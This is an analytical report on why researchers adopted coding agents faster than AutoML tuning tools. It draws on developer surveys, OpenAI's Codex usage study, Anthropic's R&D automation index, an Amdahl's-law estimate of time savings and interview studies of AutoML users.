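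| Use of AI at work, April 2026 | Academic researchers | Full-stack developers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents daily | 28% | 40% |
| Agents weekly | 9% | 11% |
| Agents monthly or less | 12% | 8% |
| No agents, but other AI tools | 25% | 16% |
| No agents yet, but plans to use them | 3% | 4% |
| No AI tools | 22% | 21% |

About 74% of the researchers and 75% of the developers used AI of some kind. But a quarter of the researchers used only non-autonomous AI tools, compared with about a sixth of the developers. Among those who used agents, researchers used them less often than developers did.

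Even this difference may be chance. Stack Overflow did not publish the number of researchers who answered, but it was probably small. The percentages for software architects are exactly what a group of 27 people would produce (14 daily users, seven weekly users and so on). If 60 researchers answered, the margin of error on their 28% would be about plus or minus 11 points, nearly the whole gap with the developers' 40%. Stack Overflow suggests that researchers lack the productivity goals of a normal workplace and may worry more about accuracy, but this is a guess, since its chart of opinions by job title leaves researchers out.

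The category "academic researcher" also covers every field, so it includes both a historian who writes the odd script and a doctoral student who trains language models. A machine learning researcher at a company might choose a different category. Machine learning researchers probably use agents more than other academics, because they spend more of their time on code and know the underlying models well, but the surveys don't seem to contain any direct evidence for this.

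GitHub data are only weak evidence that machine learning people are ahead in adoption. In the February count by Robbes and colleagues, projects with the topic label "machine-learning" or "deep-learning" had adoption rates close to the average of around 22%. Rates were much higher, from 35% to 80%, among projects about agents, chatbots and language models, many of which build the tools in question. These labels describe a project's subject, not its contributors, and a popular machine learning library may have more engineers than researchers working on it.

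Public repositories can be a misleading guide to agent use, even at companies at the centre of the field. In the April count, agent files or instructions to ignore them appeared in 24.49% of the established projects of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets, and in 26.17% of the chip maker Nvidia's, compared with 14.70% overall. The share was only 10.54% at Google, which sells its own coding agents. This probably doesn't mean that Google's programmers avoid agents, because its public projects are a small and unusual part of its work.

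Robbes and colleagues found that Jupyter notebooks, in which many data scientists and researchers run experiments one step at a time, featured in 0.42% of the new projects that had adopted agents, against 0.87% of the older ones. People who work in notebooks may have been slower to adopt agents, or they may have adopted them and stopped using notebooks, since an agent can just as easily write and run a plain script.

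*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label each user of OpenAI's agent, Codex, by the kind of work in their recent requests. Machine learning and AI engineers made up 5% of users with business accounts and 6% of those with personal accounts, and research engineers made up another 0.5% and 1.0%. Codex had more than five million weekly users in early June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), so roughly 250,000 to 300,000 of them were doing machine learning engineering. Some were surely students new to the field. We can't calculate a rate of uptake without knowing how many people do this kind of work.

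### Inside OpenAI

The study by Johnston and colleagues is the most detailed account of agent use at a laboratory, and the only evidence here on a group made up largely of people who work on frontier models. It uses OpenAI's records up to 11 June 2026 to compare three groups: people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an outside organisation, and OpenAI's staff. Programs classified the requests, so the researchers did not read the messages.

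The study measures uptake as the share of Codex or ChatGPT users who used Codex at least once in 28 days. This is a loose measure, since a single request counts. It includes fewer than 1% of personal users, 17.3% of organisational users and almost all OpenAI staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* (2026) puts the staff figure at nearly 98%, up from roughly 40% in August 2025. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share among outside organisations was barely above zero that August.

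The 17.3% does not measure how many of these people use coding agents. It leaves out Claude Code, Cursor and every other rival, so a programmer who chats with ChatGPT but codes with Claude Code is counted as not using an agent. The group also includes lawyers, recruiters and others who may never have needed to write code.

Johnston and colleagues measured depth of use by counting output tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates. Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens for personal users, 63.3% for outside organisations and 99.8% for OpenAI staff, and ChatGPT produced the rest. These shares depend heavily on the most active users. If nine people each get 10,000 tokens from ChatGPT and a tenth gets 900,000 from Codex, Codex produces 91% of the group's tokens, but the average of the ten individual Codex shares is only 10%.

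Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens for engineers at outside organisations, but only 26.8% for the average engineer. The gap is much smaller at OpenAI. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts the average employee's share above 85%, up from less than 10% through August 2025. So agents had become the usual tool for most of the staff, and the 99.8% overall share there does not come only from a few enthusiasts.

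The median OpenAI researcher generated 56 times as many output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. The figure was 32 times for customer support, 27 times for engineering and 13 times for the legal team. These figures are relative to each group's own starting point, and OpenAI published no absolute levels, so we don't know whether researchers are now its heaviest users or are catching up with the engineers.

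A 56-fold increase in tokens also doesn't mean 56 times as much work. A researcher who asks ChatGPT for a plotting function gets the function and perhaps a few lines of explanation. If she asks an agent for the plot, it also generates tokens to search her files, edit them, test the code and try again if the first attempt fails. She could use ten times as many tokens and end up with the same plot. Johnston and colleagues attribute the growth partly to this move from chat to agents and partly to more intensive use.

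Other measures also show that OpenAI's staff use agents differently from outside users. Only 10.7% of the employees who used Codex in the week before 11 June ran just one agent at a time, compared with about 67% of organisational users. The median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. Some outside users are also handing over larger jobs. In a small sample of personal accounts, the share who sent at least one request that would take a skilled person over eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A language model estimated those hours, and the sample included only people who had let OpenAI train on their data.

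There are good reasons to doubt that uptake is this high at other laboratories. OpenAI puts no limit on its employees' use of AI, and they know the models unusually well and can ask the people who build Codex for help. A university group that pays for each request works under very different conditions. Four of the six people who wrote the study are OpenAI staff, and the other two worked on it as paid contractors. The Next Web points out that nobody outside the company has verified the numbers. Johnston and colleagues do mention a company-wide effort, with training sessions and regular feedback, during the months when Codex use rose fastest in the legal and recruiting teams, so The Next Web is not quite fair to complain that the study does not address whether OpenAI encourages its employees to use Codex. That effort makes the near-universal uptake less surprising, and the figures don't show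 how many researchers would have switched without it.

### Agents beside AutoML

An ideal comparison would repeat Bouthillier and Varoquaux's questions, but ask conference authors whether they used an agent, rather than a tuning method, for one particular paper. None of the surveys above did this. The nearest figures mostly differ in who answered and what counted as use. The growth of a single product is the best match, because for both kinds of tool the same organisation asked about a product at least twice.

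| Measure | AutoML | Coding agents | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of one product in about a year | Google Cloud AutoML nearly doubled among Kaggle's data scientists by 2019, to no more than about 8% | Claude Code rose from about 3% to 39% of professional developers by mid-2026 in the surveys by JetBrains | Nearly, though the professions differ |
| Researchers | Between 5% and 9% of NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020 authors used a search method beyond grid or random search | Stack Overflow found that 28% of academic researchers used agents daily in April 2026, and 49% at least sometimes | No. The authors described one machine learning paper, while the academics came from any field and described their work in general |
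| Members of a large website | Between 9% and 26% of Kaggle's 2019 respondents used a named tool | 59% of respondents to Stack Overflow used agents at some frequency in April 2026 | Roughly, but 64% of the Kaggle group skipped the question |
| Professionals | 69% of teams had at least partly adopted automated tuning or model selection in the survey by van der Blom and colleagues | 90% of professional developers used agents weekly in mid-2026, according to JetBrains | No. One counts teams that *can* do something, the other people who do it |
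| Public projects on GitHub | 21,981 projects imported an AutoML tool by December 2021, out of an unknown total | Robbes and colleagues estimate 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects by February 2026 | No. The AutoML count has no denominator and includes tiny projects |
| Research laboratories | Laboratories reported more adoption than any other group in the survey by van der Blom and colleagues | Nearly 98% of OpenAI staff used Codex by June 2026, in the data of Johnston and colleagues | No. One is a survey of many laboratories, the other the records of a single company that makes the tool |

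## Which parts of research work does each tool take over?

An AutoML tool takes over one step of a research project, choosing configurations, once the code, the search space and the score exist. A coding agent takes over much of the earlier work of writing, understanding, fixing and running code. It can also help with the analysis and the paper. The table below compares the two on the image classifier project.

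| Step | AutoML tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Nothing | Searches the literature and suggests ideas |
| Collecting and preparing photographs | Very little, though some tools clean tables of data and build features from them | Writes and runs scripts that download, check and split the photographs |
| Writing the training code | Nothing, unless she uses a service that supplies its own models | Writes most or all of it |
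| Running the code and fixing crashes | Starts the trials and may stop weak ones early | Runs the code, reads the error messages and edits the files |
| Tuning | Chooses the configurations | Tries values itself or writes a script for a tuning library |
| Analysing the results | Ranks the configurations by score | Makes plots, repeats runs and drafts an interpretation |
| Writing up | Some tools produce a report of the search | Drafts and formats the paper |
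| Judging whether the result is sound and worth publishing | Nothing | Can review a draft if she asks |

These are the steps each tool can attempt, though an agent may do a step badly. How much a tool helps also depends on how long each step used to take.

### Where the time goes

The evidence on time spent is poor. Between October 2019 and March 2020, Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who used AutoML at work and asked each about one project. In *Whither AutoML?* (2021), the participants estimated that preparing data took roughly half of their time and that they did about 80% of the preparation tasks by hand. If those tasks all took equally long, manual data preparation took about 40% of their time.

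The 16 users applied AutoML mainly to the modelling in the middle of the project. Eleven used it to tune hyperparameters, and four used it to search for architectures. Twelve collected their own data, all by hand. Of the fifteen who cleaned or reshaped data, only three got any help from an AutoML tool. Most also wrote at least part of their reports themselves, often because they had to explain the results to colleagues.

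Some participants said that AutoML had cut their model development time by a factor of ten. But five of the six with a background in machine learning research said that model development took up only a fraction of their time, so even a tenfold gain there would have saved them little. AutoML could also create work. One user of a cloud service spent a considerable part of each project rearranging data into the form the service accepted. Another took longer with AutoML than without it, because the tool offered so many unfamiliar types of model that they kept stopping to explore them.

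These are estimates from memory by a small group, nine of whom the interviewers found through personal connections. Only two had machine learning research as their job, and none had a coding agent. Researchers who test a new method on a public data set probably spend less time on data and more on code than these participants did. The study is therefore good evidence about what AutoML left to its users, but any calculation for machine learning researchers has to assume the share of time they spend on each step.

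### What a saving on one step is worth

Let $p$ be the share of a person's working time that a tool affects, and $s$ the factor by which it speeds up that share. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes $1-p$ for the unaffected part and $p/s$ for the rest, so

$$\text{overall speed} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run when they can speed up only part of it.

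For AutoML, we assume that $p$ is 5%. The typical conference author in Bouthillier and Varoquaux's survey trained fewer than 50 models to explore the settings. A researcher who spends half an hour on each of 50 runs, choosing the values, starting the run and reading the result, spends 25 hours on tuning, or 5% of a 500-hour project. Half an hour is probably an overestimate, since the computer does most of the work. A tool that eliminated those 25 hours would make her 1.05 times as fast.

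Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing, debugging and running code, and a coding agent makes this part three times as fast. In a 40-hour week, her 16 hours of coding shrink to 5 hours and 20 minutes. She finishes the week's work in 29 hours and 20 minutes, which makes her 1.36 times as fast. If the agent did all the coding and took none of her time, she would still have 24 hours of other work, so she would be 1.67 times as fast.

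No survey supports the 5% or the 40%, so it is worth seeing how far the answer moves with them:

| Assumed share of time affected ($p$) | 3 times as fast there | 10 times as fast there | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

A better AutoML tool hardly changes the first row, because tuning takes so little of the researcher's time. For agents, the assumed share of the work matters more than the assumed speed-up over most of the table. When $p$ is 40%, going from 10 times as fast to infinitely fast raises the overall speed-up from 1.56 to 1.67, while raising $p$ to 60% at 10 times as fast brings it to 2.17. An agent that does a mediocre job of coding, preparing data and drafting text may therefore save more time than one that is excellent at coding but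 does nothing else.

The value of $s$ should include the time she spends instructing the agent and checking its work. If she needs five hours a week to review the agent's code in the example above, her gain falls from 1.36 to 1.17. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic had a similar problem when human code review became the bottleneck as its model, Claude, wrote more of the code, and the company described this as a case of Amdahl's law.

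The formula gives only a speed gain, on a fixed set of tasks, and it leaves out the time she spends waiting for processors.

### What people hand to agents

OpenAI's study of Codex has the most detailed breakdown of the work that people delegate. Johnston and colleagues had a language model put each request into one category according to the outcome that the user wanted. Among OpenAI's staff, outside organisations and people with personal accounts alike, the most common categories were all parts of software production:

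- *Engineering operations* includes setting up computing environments, managing repositories and running batches of jobs.
- *Code implementation* is writing new code, restructuring old code and fixing bugs.
- *Code understanding* covers questions about how existing code works, and planning changes to it.
- *Code validation* means testing and security checks.
- *Application management* is a further category of software work.

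Only one of the five categories is mainly about producing or changing code. Asking the agent why a classifier ignores half of the photographs counts as code understanding, while asking it to install the right version of PyTorch on a rented machine counts as engineering operations. Engineering operations made up the largest share of use both at OpenAI and in the outside organisations for which the study had job titles.

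OpenAI's own staff used Codex for a wider mix of work than outside organisations did, with more requests in the category called "research". That category covers searches of the web, internal documents, competitors and financial markets, not designing experiments. A request to interpret an experiment would fall under data analysis. None of the main categories covers choosing what to study, so the classification would not show whether OpenAI's researchers often ask Codex for research ideas.

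Engineering and coding was also the largest category for OpenAI's data science and research staff, whom OpenAI grouped together. That ranking is by output tokens, which Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future* (2026) notes are not the same as completed work or economic value. Token counts probably overstate the coding share for researchers, because a short answer about which experiment to drop uses very few tokens but might save a week.

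Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work the AI does, using a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

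Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 90% as the share of work on which Claude collaborates with staff, but that share includes the 26% that Claude leads. That leaves about 64% or slightly more at AL3, where people still direct the work closely.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced. A model might well overrate its own contribution. But that bias would have to change a great deal to raise the figure from less than 1% to 26% within six months, so the rise is more believable than the exact level.

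The 26% may not be the right value for $p$ in the formula, where it would give a speed of at most 1.35. Work at AL3 presumably saves some time too, supervising work at AL4 takes time, and the index may not weight tasks by the hours that people used to spend on them. Claude may also lead some work that nobody would have done without it.

It is also unclear how closely people supervise agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People can't have read everything those agents did, so they must often have supervised them by looking at the results.

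Supervision lowers $s$ in the formula. Suppose an agent does a job that would have taken the researcher six hours. If it needs one hour of her attention, $s$ is 6. If she has to spend a second hour fixing its work, $s$ falls to 3.

### Two research questions and a six-day deadline

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic describe tasks that somebody had already defined. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so that an agent could not look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when new data differ too much from the data that a model was prepared for, in models that make predictions from tables.

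For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. It was given $3,000 for use of the model, money for processors and a computer with internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the result as conference reviewers would.

Both rejected it. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on data tables got a 1.

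The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed the machines that crashed and compiled finished documents. When four rented machines kept restarting because a system folder was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it. The researchers had to repair one bug in the program around the model. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they gave no help with the experiments. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

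The agents failed at deciding what to do with that engineering. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, but they tested them on small or artificial data sets and gave up on them quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried several signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

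Neither agent ran out of resources. Both finished with more than half of the money for the model unspent.

Each agent could also send its draft to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. In 15 rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same data and methods. The reviews mixed the fatal problems with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

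The writing was weak as well. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The paper on personas had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the original, and cited 16 works, compared with 52. Agents can attempt the write-up, but a researcher would have had to redo it.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral, because they knew an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think the papers were too poor for it to matter. The AI reviewer's negative reviews support this view only weakly, because it never saw a good paper and might have rejected one too. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Codex, produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem was probably not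 specific to one model or the program around it.

A coding agent helps a researcher much more with coding than with the rest of her work. If coding takes 40% of her time, even an agent that did all of it perfectly would make her at most 1.67 times as fast overall.

### Do choosing and judging stay with people?

In mid-2026, people still did most of the choosing and judging. A person writes the prompt for a task at AL4, and Anthropic reported no measured work at AL5, where an AI would identify the problem itself. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents in their study a question, but the agents still misjudged what would count as an answer.

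There is a serious argument that this won't last, because much AI research may not need the kind of judgement that the agents lacked. When a researcher can reduce a problem to a score, an agent can try one change after another and keep what works. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts this way, on tasks that included speeding up the training of a small language model and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. They say they don't know how much of the work at the leading laboratories is like this. If most of it is, the agents' failure on two open-ended questions is weak evidence of how fast those laboratories could automate their research.

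Agents have also had papers accepted. The AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana, produced three manuscripts for a workshop at ICLR 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Zochi, from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped to prepare the manuscript. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because a developer can easily submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

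That disagreement also weakens the claim that judgement is a human strength. If expert reviewers are so inconsistent, an AI reviewer would not have to be very good to match them, and the one in the study by Kirgis and colleagues noticed many of the right problems. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that researchers could use a reliable AI judge of research to train better research agents. Nobody has shown that such a judge exists, since both papers the AI reviewer assessed were bad.

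Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and on more papers. A better result would be stronger evidence than the rise in Anthropic's index, because the graders would have no product to sell. The index can rise quickly while people still choose every question, since a task counts as AL4 even when a person sets it and checks the result.

Anthropic expects people to keep control of the direction of research while efficiency continues to grow. In this scenario, according to The Decoder, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. The formula gives such a hundredfold gain per person only if $p$ is at least 99%. Everything that people still did, including choosing the problems, reviewing the code and deciding whether to believe the results, would have to fit into 1% of the time that the work takes today. Code review already holds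 up Anthropic's engineers, so a gain of that size would require the company to hand over most of the judging as well.

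## Why did researchers take up coding agents but keep tuning by hand?

Researchers probably took up coding agents but kept tuning by hand mainly because agents help with more of their work and become useful sooner than AutoML. AutoML saves some hours of tuning, but only after the researcher has written working code and defined a search space and a score. A coding agent can help within minutes on almost any step that involves code. Free access, support from employers and better models also helped agents spread, but none of these explains the gap on its own. No one seems to have asked the same researchers about both tools, so this comparison combines interviews about AutoML with surveys and usage records for agents.

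### What AutoML users and non-users said

Most of the interviews about AutoML were with people in companies. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, spoke to 29 data scientists, analysts and managers. Eight used AutoML or led teams that did, ten were experimenting with it, and eleven knew about it but had no plans to use it. Several thought AutoML solved the wrong problem, because building the model was already quick. One said a project needed a huge amount of code to prepare the data and "a tiny bit of code for the model". Interviewees also disliked moving work back and forth between programs and worried that untrained colleagues would make bad models faster, which one compared to giving a child a loaded gun.

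Xin and colleagues interviewed 16 users, who rated their tools on a five-point scale. Ease of use scored highest, averaging 4.4. Transparency scored lowest (2.8), followed by how much of the project the tool covered (3.3) and customizability (3.4). One participant could not reproduce the 94% accuracy that a tool had reported, spent hours trying to work out how it had built its model, and went back to building models by hand.

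*AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports similar complaints from 19 users, gathered between May and July 2022. The users wanted more control over the tools and more information about how the tools reached their results, and 13 were concerned about privacy. They also found ways around the tools' limits. One researcher's voice application transcribed "7 to 9" as "729", so she asked her participants to say "7 to 9 AM". A health organisation in Kenya was building its own AutoML tool, partly to support Swahili. Most of the 19 decided case by case whether to use AutoML.

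Privacy matters little to someone who tests a new method on public photographs. Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, came closer to everyday research, since 14 of their 20 interviewees worked in academia. They identified six goals that people pursue when they tune, and then asked 71 survey respondents which of these they shared:

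| Goal | What it means | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Increase model performance | A better score than the previous version of the model | Over 97% |
| Decrease necessary computations | Less processor time for a result that is good enough | 77% |
| Decrease practitioner effort | Less time spent learning and setting up tools | 76% |
| Increase model comprehension | Being able to predict how a change in the settings will change the model | 69% |
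| Satisfy requirements | Meeting the demands of clients, ethics committees or the available equipment | 63% |
| Comply with target audience | Using a method that readers or colleagues expect | 58% |

Developers of tuning methods mostly compete on the score they reach with a given number of training runs. But more than two thirds of the respondents also wanted to understand their model, and they mainly tried to do so by tuning it by hand. Interviewees described guessing what a setting did, changing it and checking the guess straight away.

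The study also lists 14 circumstances that affect the choice of method. Three concern the person's own knowledge: how well she understands the search method, how well she understands the model, and what has worked for her before. Four are social, namely the published literature, colleagues' advice, how far her field accepts advanced methods, and competition for shared processors. The other seven are technical:

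- the computing power available
- the cost of one training run
- whether she can trace how the method chose its values
- whether the software is already set up
- how many runs can go in parallel
- the size of the search space
- how easy the tool is to use

Respondents rated ease of use and the size of the search space as most relevant. They were a small group of volunteers, and only 31 of the 71 finished the questionnaire.

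Mila also asked its own researchers why they avoided automatic tuning. They found the tools complicated, lacked computing power, and believed they did better by hand. Mila does not say how many people it asked.

### Does experience make people better at tuning?

The belief that a skilled person can tune well by hand has some experimental support. Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, gave 31 people up to two hours each to tune the same neural network, which sorted photographs into ten categories. They kept the network's design and the data set's name secret so that nobody could rely on settings they already knew to work.

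Each participant had to choose four settings, such as the number of passes through the data, and could also change 11 others that started at common default values. Participants could watch the training live on a web page and cancel a run that looked bad. At the end, the researchers trained each person's chosen configuration ten times from different random starting points and measured its accuracy on photographs not used in the tuning.

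People with more months of deep learning experience tended to reach higher final accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.60 (1 would be a perfect match). The 11 "experts", who had more than nine months of experience, also reached 25% and 50% accuracy in fewer attempts than the eight novices. Novices often guessed and changed the optional settings right away. Most of the more experienced participants left those settings at their defaults for the first run and built on the result. Everyone who started from the defaults finished above 50%, and the whole group averaged 55.9%.

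It doesn't follow that these people would have beaten an AutoML tool, because none of them competed against one. Anand and colleagues did train 320 random configurations, which averaged 41.8%. But a random search keeps its best attempt, so its average is the wrong number to compare with a person's final choice. The participants tried 463 configurations in all, or about 15 each. If a random search also had 15 attempts, the chance that at least one would land among the best tenth of random configurations is

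$$1 - 0.9^{15} \approx 0.79$$

Whether that would be enough to beat the experts depends on how good the best tenth is. Hasebrook and colleagues know of no hard evidence that manual tuning outperforms methods such as Bayesian optimization. The 2020 tuning competition, in which nearly every team beat random search, suggests the opposite, but its entrants had far more than 15 training runs for each problem.

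Researchers are right that their experience helps with tuning, at least on one image task with a small group of participants. They have much less reason to think it helps more than an automated search does. Experience can also improve a search, since someone who knows roughly which learning rates work well can define a smaller search space.

### How much of the work each tool covers

The sociologist Everett Rogers named five attributes of an innovation that affect how quickly people adopt it: its advantage over the old way, its compatibility with existing habits, its complexity, how easily people can try it on a small scale, and how visible its results are to others. Coding agents compare well with AutoML on most of the five, and probably best on advantage over the old way.

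If what matters is how much of a person's work a tool covers, people who spend most of their time on code should have taken up agents first, and AutoML users should report small savings overall. The evidence fits both predictions. In the organisations for which Johnston and colleagues had job titles, the average engineer got 26.8% of their output tokens from Codex in June 2026, against 15.2% for people working with data and analytics and 1.9% for legal staff. OpenAI's engineers also moved to Codex months before its lawyers and recruiters. Most of the research-trained AutoML users in the study by Xin and colleagues had little model-development time to save. The figures for agents may also reflect that engineers find a new programming tool easier to install and judge than lawyers do.

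People also had trouble seeing any advantage in the better tuning methods. About three quarters of Hasebrook and colleagues' respondents felt they had improved their model's performance, and most saw no notable difference between the methods in this respect. Someone who tunes by hand and gets a decent result does not find out what a Bayesian search would have given her. When an agent fixes a crashing script, she and her colleagues can see within minutes that it worked. There seems to be no data on how much this visibility contributed, but it must have helped.

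But coverage can't be the whole explanation. Most conference authors tune their models, so most could have saved a little time with a tuning library. If the libraries had no drawbacks, we would expect those authors to have used them.

### Set-up effort and processor time

Getting this saving took extra work. One of Hasebrook and colleagues' interviewees described writing code to wrap every model and scripts to run the search on a cluster, a shared group of computers. Some participants refused to set up new tools and used whatever was already installed, even if it gave worse results. About 90% of the survey respondents considered whether the software was ready to use.

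Suppose a researcher needs 15 hours to learn a tuning library and connect it to her lab's cluster, and three hours to adapt it to each later project. The library saves her eight hours of manual tuning per project. She is seven hours behind after the first project, two hours behind after the second, and three hours ahead after the third. If each project takes four months, she needs about a year to gain those three hours. An agent that takes four hours to learn and saves five hours a week puts her ahead within the first week. These numbers are invented, but a tool that saves time only once per project has to save a lot of it to justify much preparation.

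Good design can reduce the preparation. Mila and IBM developed Oríon, a tuning library, with this complaint in mind. In their example, a researcher adds two lines to her training script and starts the search with one command. Ease of use was the best-rated quality of AutoML in the study by Xin and colleagues, but the ratings came from people who had already finished the set-up. Open-source tools scored lowest for ease of use (3.8), partly because searches crashed when they ran out of memory. All five users of open-source tools in that study had research backgrounds, so their complaints are the most relevant here.

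People can also try an agent on something small. In May 2026, 70.2% of the Codex users whom Johnston and colleagues sampled from personal accounts sent at least one request that would have taken a skilled person an hour or more, up from 35.4% in December 2025. The share may have risen because users started with minor jobs and handed over larger ones as they came to trust the tool, or because the models improved or newer users were more ambitious from the start. AutoML users made small trials too, but some of the people Xin and colleagues interviewed used it only for prototypes, because they lacked confidence in its performance on the final model.

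AutoML tools also use up processor time allocated to the researcher or her group. In a study by Hasebrook and colleagues, one scientist reported tuning by hand to avoid arguments with coworkers over shared machines. A coding agent's language model runs on the provider's computers, and the user or an employer pays for it. If this difference mattered, we would expect more AutoML at well-equipped organisations and more use of agents where they are free to the user. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland found AutoML more widely used or explored at larger organisations, and research laboratories reported the most adoption in the survey by van der Blom and colleagues. OpenAI's staff can use Codex without limits.

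Yet scarce processors are a weaker reason to avoid AutoML than they seem. The typical author in the 2020 conference survey trained up to 50 models, and a Bayesian search can also stop after 50. The search needs more models than manual tuning only if the researcher is good at choosing her first few values. Three scientists told Hasebrook and colleagues that they tuned by hand because they could predict what a given value would do. Competition for shared processors was the least relevant of the 14 factors in the survey, though the amount of computing power available ranked fairly high. The shortage was real, but researchers also tuned by hand in large part because they trusted their own judgement.

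### Checking and correcting the result

Opacity alone can't explain why researchers took up coding agents but not AutoML. Many AutoML users complained that they could not see how the tool worked. Two of the people Sun and colleagues interviewed called AutoML a "double black-box" because it hides how it built a model that is itself hard to understand. But coding agents run on language models, which are at least as opaque.

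Ease of checking a tool's output does not seem to explain why researchers took up coding agents but kept tuning by hand. Johnston and colleagues describe software as a field where AI output is comparatively easy to verify, because a person can read the code and run it. Tuning results should be even easier to check, since a tuning library returns a short list of values and a score, and anyone can train the model again to confirm them. The complaint about transparency also came mostly from users of commercial cloud services, who rated their tools 2.2 out of five for transparency in the study by Xin and colleagues. Users of open-source tools rated theirs 3.6.

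More likely, researchers miss knowing why a setting worked. A search shows that a learning rate of 0.0003 worked best, but not why, and a researcher has to explain in her paper what makes her method work. Hasebrook and colleagues' interviewees preferred to tune by hand when they had altered a network's structure and did not know what problems to expect. One of Xin and colleagues' participants switched to manual work as soon as a task became unusual. New methods are unusual by definition, so this reason applies to researchers more than to most people. This explanation isn't decisive, because respondents who used Bayesian optimization also thought it suited the goal of understanding their model.

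Researchers also lose some understanding when they delegate their code to an agent, so the same concern should have slowed their adoption of agents. It may have done so a little. In Stack Overflow's survey, academic researchers were more likely than full-stack developers to use only non-autonomous AI tools, though that difference may be due to chance. An agent can at least answer questions about the code it has written, though the answers may be wrong.

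Correcting a bad result is much easier with an agent than with an AutoML tool. One user told Xin and colleagues that changing the data meant starting a whole new search, because the tool carried nothing over from the previous one. A researcher who dislikes an agent's plot can get it changed by typing a sentence. Johnston and colleagues cite a study of real coding-agent sessions which found that users made many corrections. People evidently tolerate many mistakes from a tool if each one is easy to fix.

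### Habits and employers

Hasebrook and colleagues found that people often tuned the way their colleagues did. Interviewees from one research group tuned by hand and those from another used Bayesian optimization, as was standard in each group. Two academics chose grid search to avoid having to explain Bayesian optimization in papers about something else. Another thought Bayesian optimization was better but tuned by hand because their research community did not value elaborate searches. Survey respondents rated such social factors below ease of use and set-up, but people are poor judges of how much their colleagues influence them.

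Programmers had already changed their habits before agents arrived. By 2025, many were asking chatbots about their code, and an agent mostly saved them the copying and pasting by working directly on their existing files. Larger changes in how people worked came later and only for some users. In one week in June 2026, about 28.6% of OpenAI's Codex users ran five or more agents at the same time at least once.

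Employers probably sped up the spread of agents, but mainly among people who would not have been the first to try them. By January 2026, OpenAI's engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, while the company's legal and recruiting teams hardly used it. Codex's share of those teams' AI use rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, during a company campaign to promote it.

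Employer pressure is a poor explanation for why academics use coding agents, because they mostly choose their own tools. About half of the academic researchers in Stack Overflow's survey used agents at least sometimes. Employers also invested in AutoML. The large organisations in Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's study did so to make their data scientists more productive, but many of the people interviewed were still only experimenting with it.

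### Better models

Agents might have become good enough when the quality of language models jumped in late 2025, but that can explain only why uptake sped up, not why it began. Uptake did accelerate at the start of 2026, but the share of professional developers using Claude Code had already roughly quadrupled between the spring and September of 2025.

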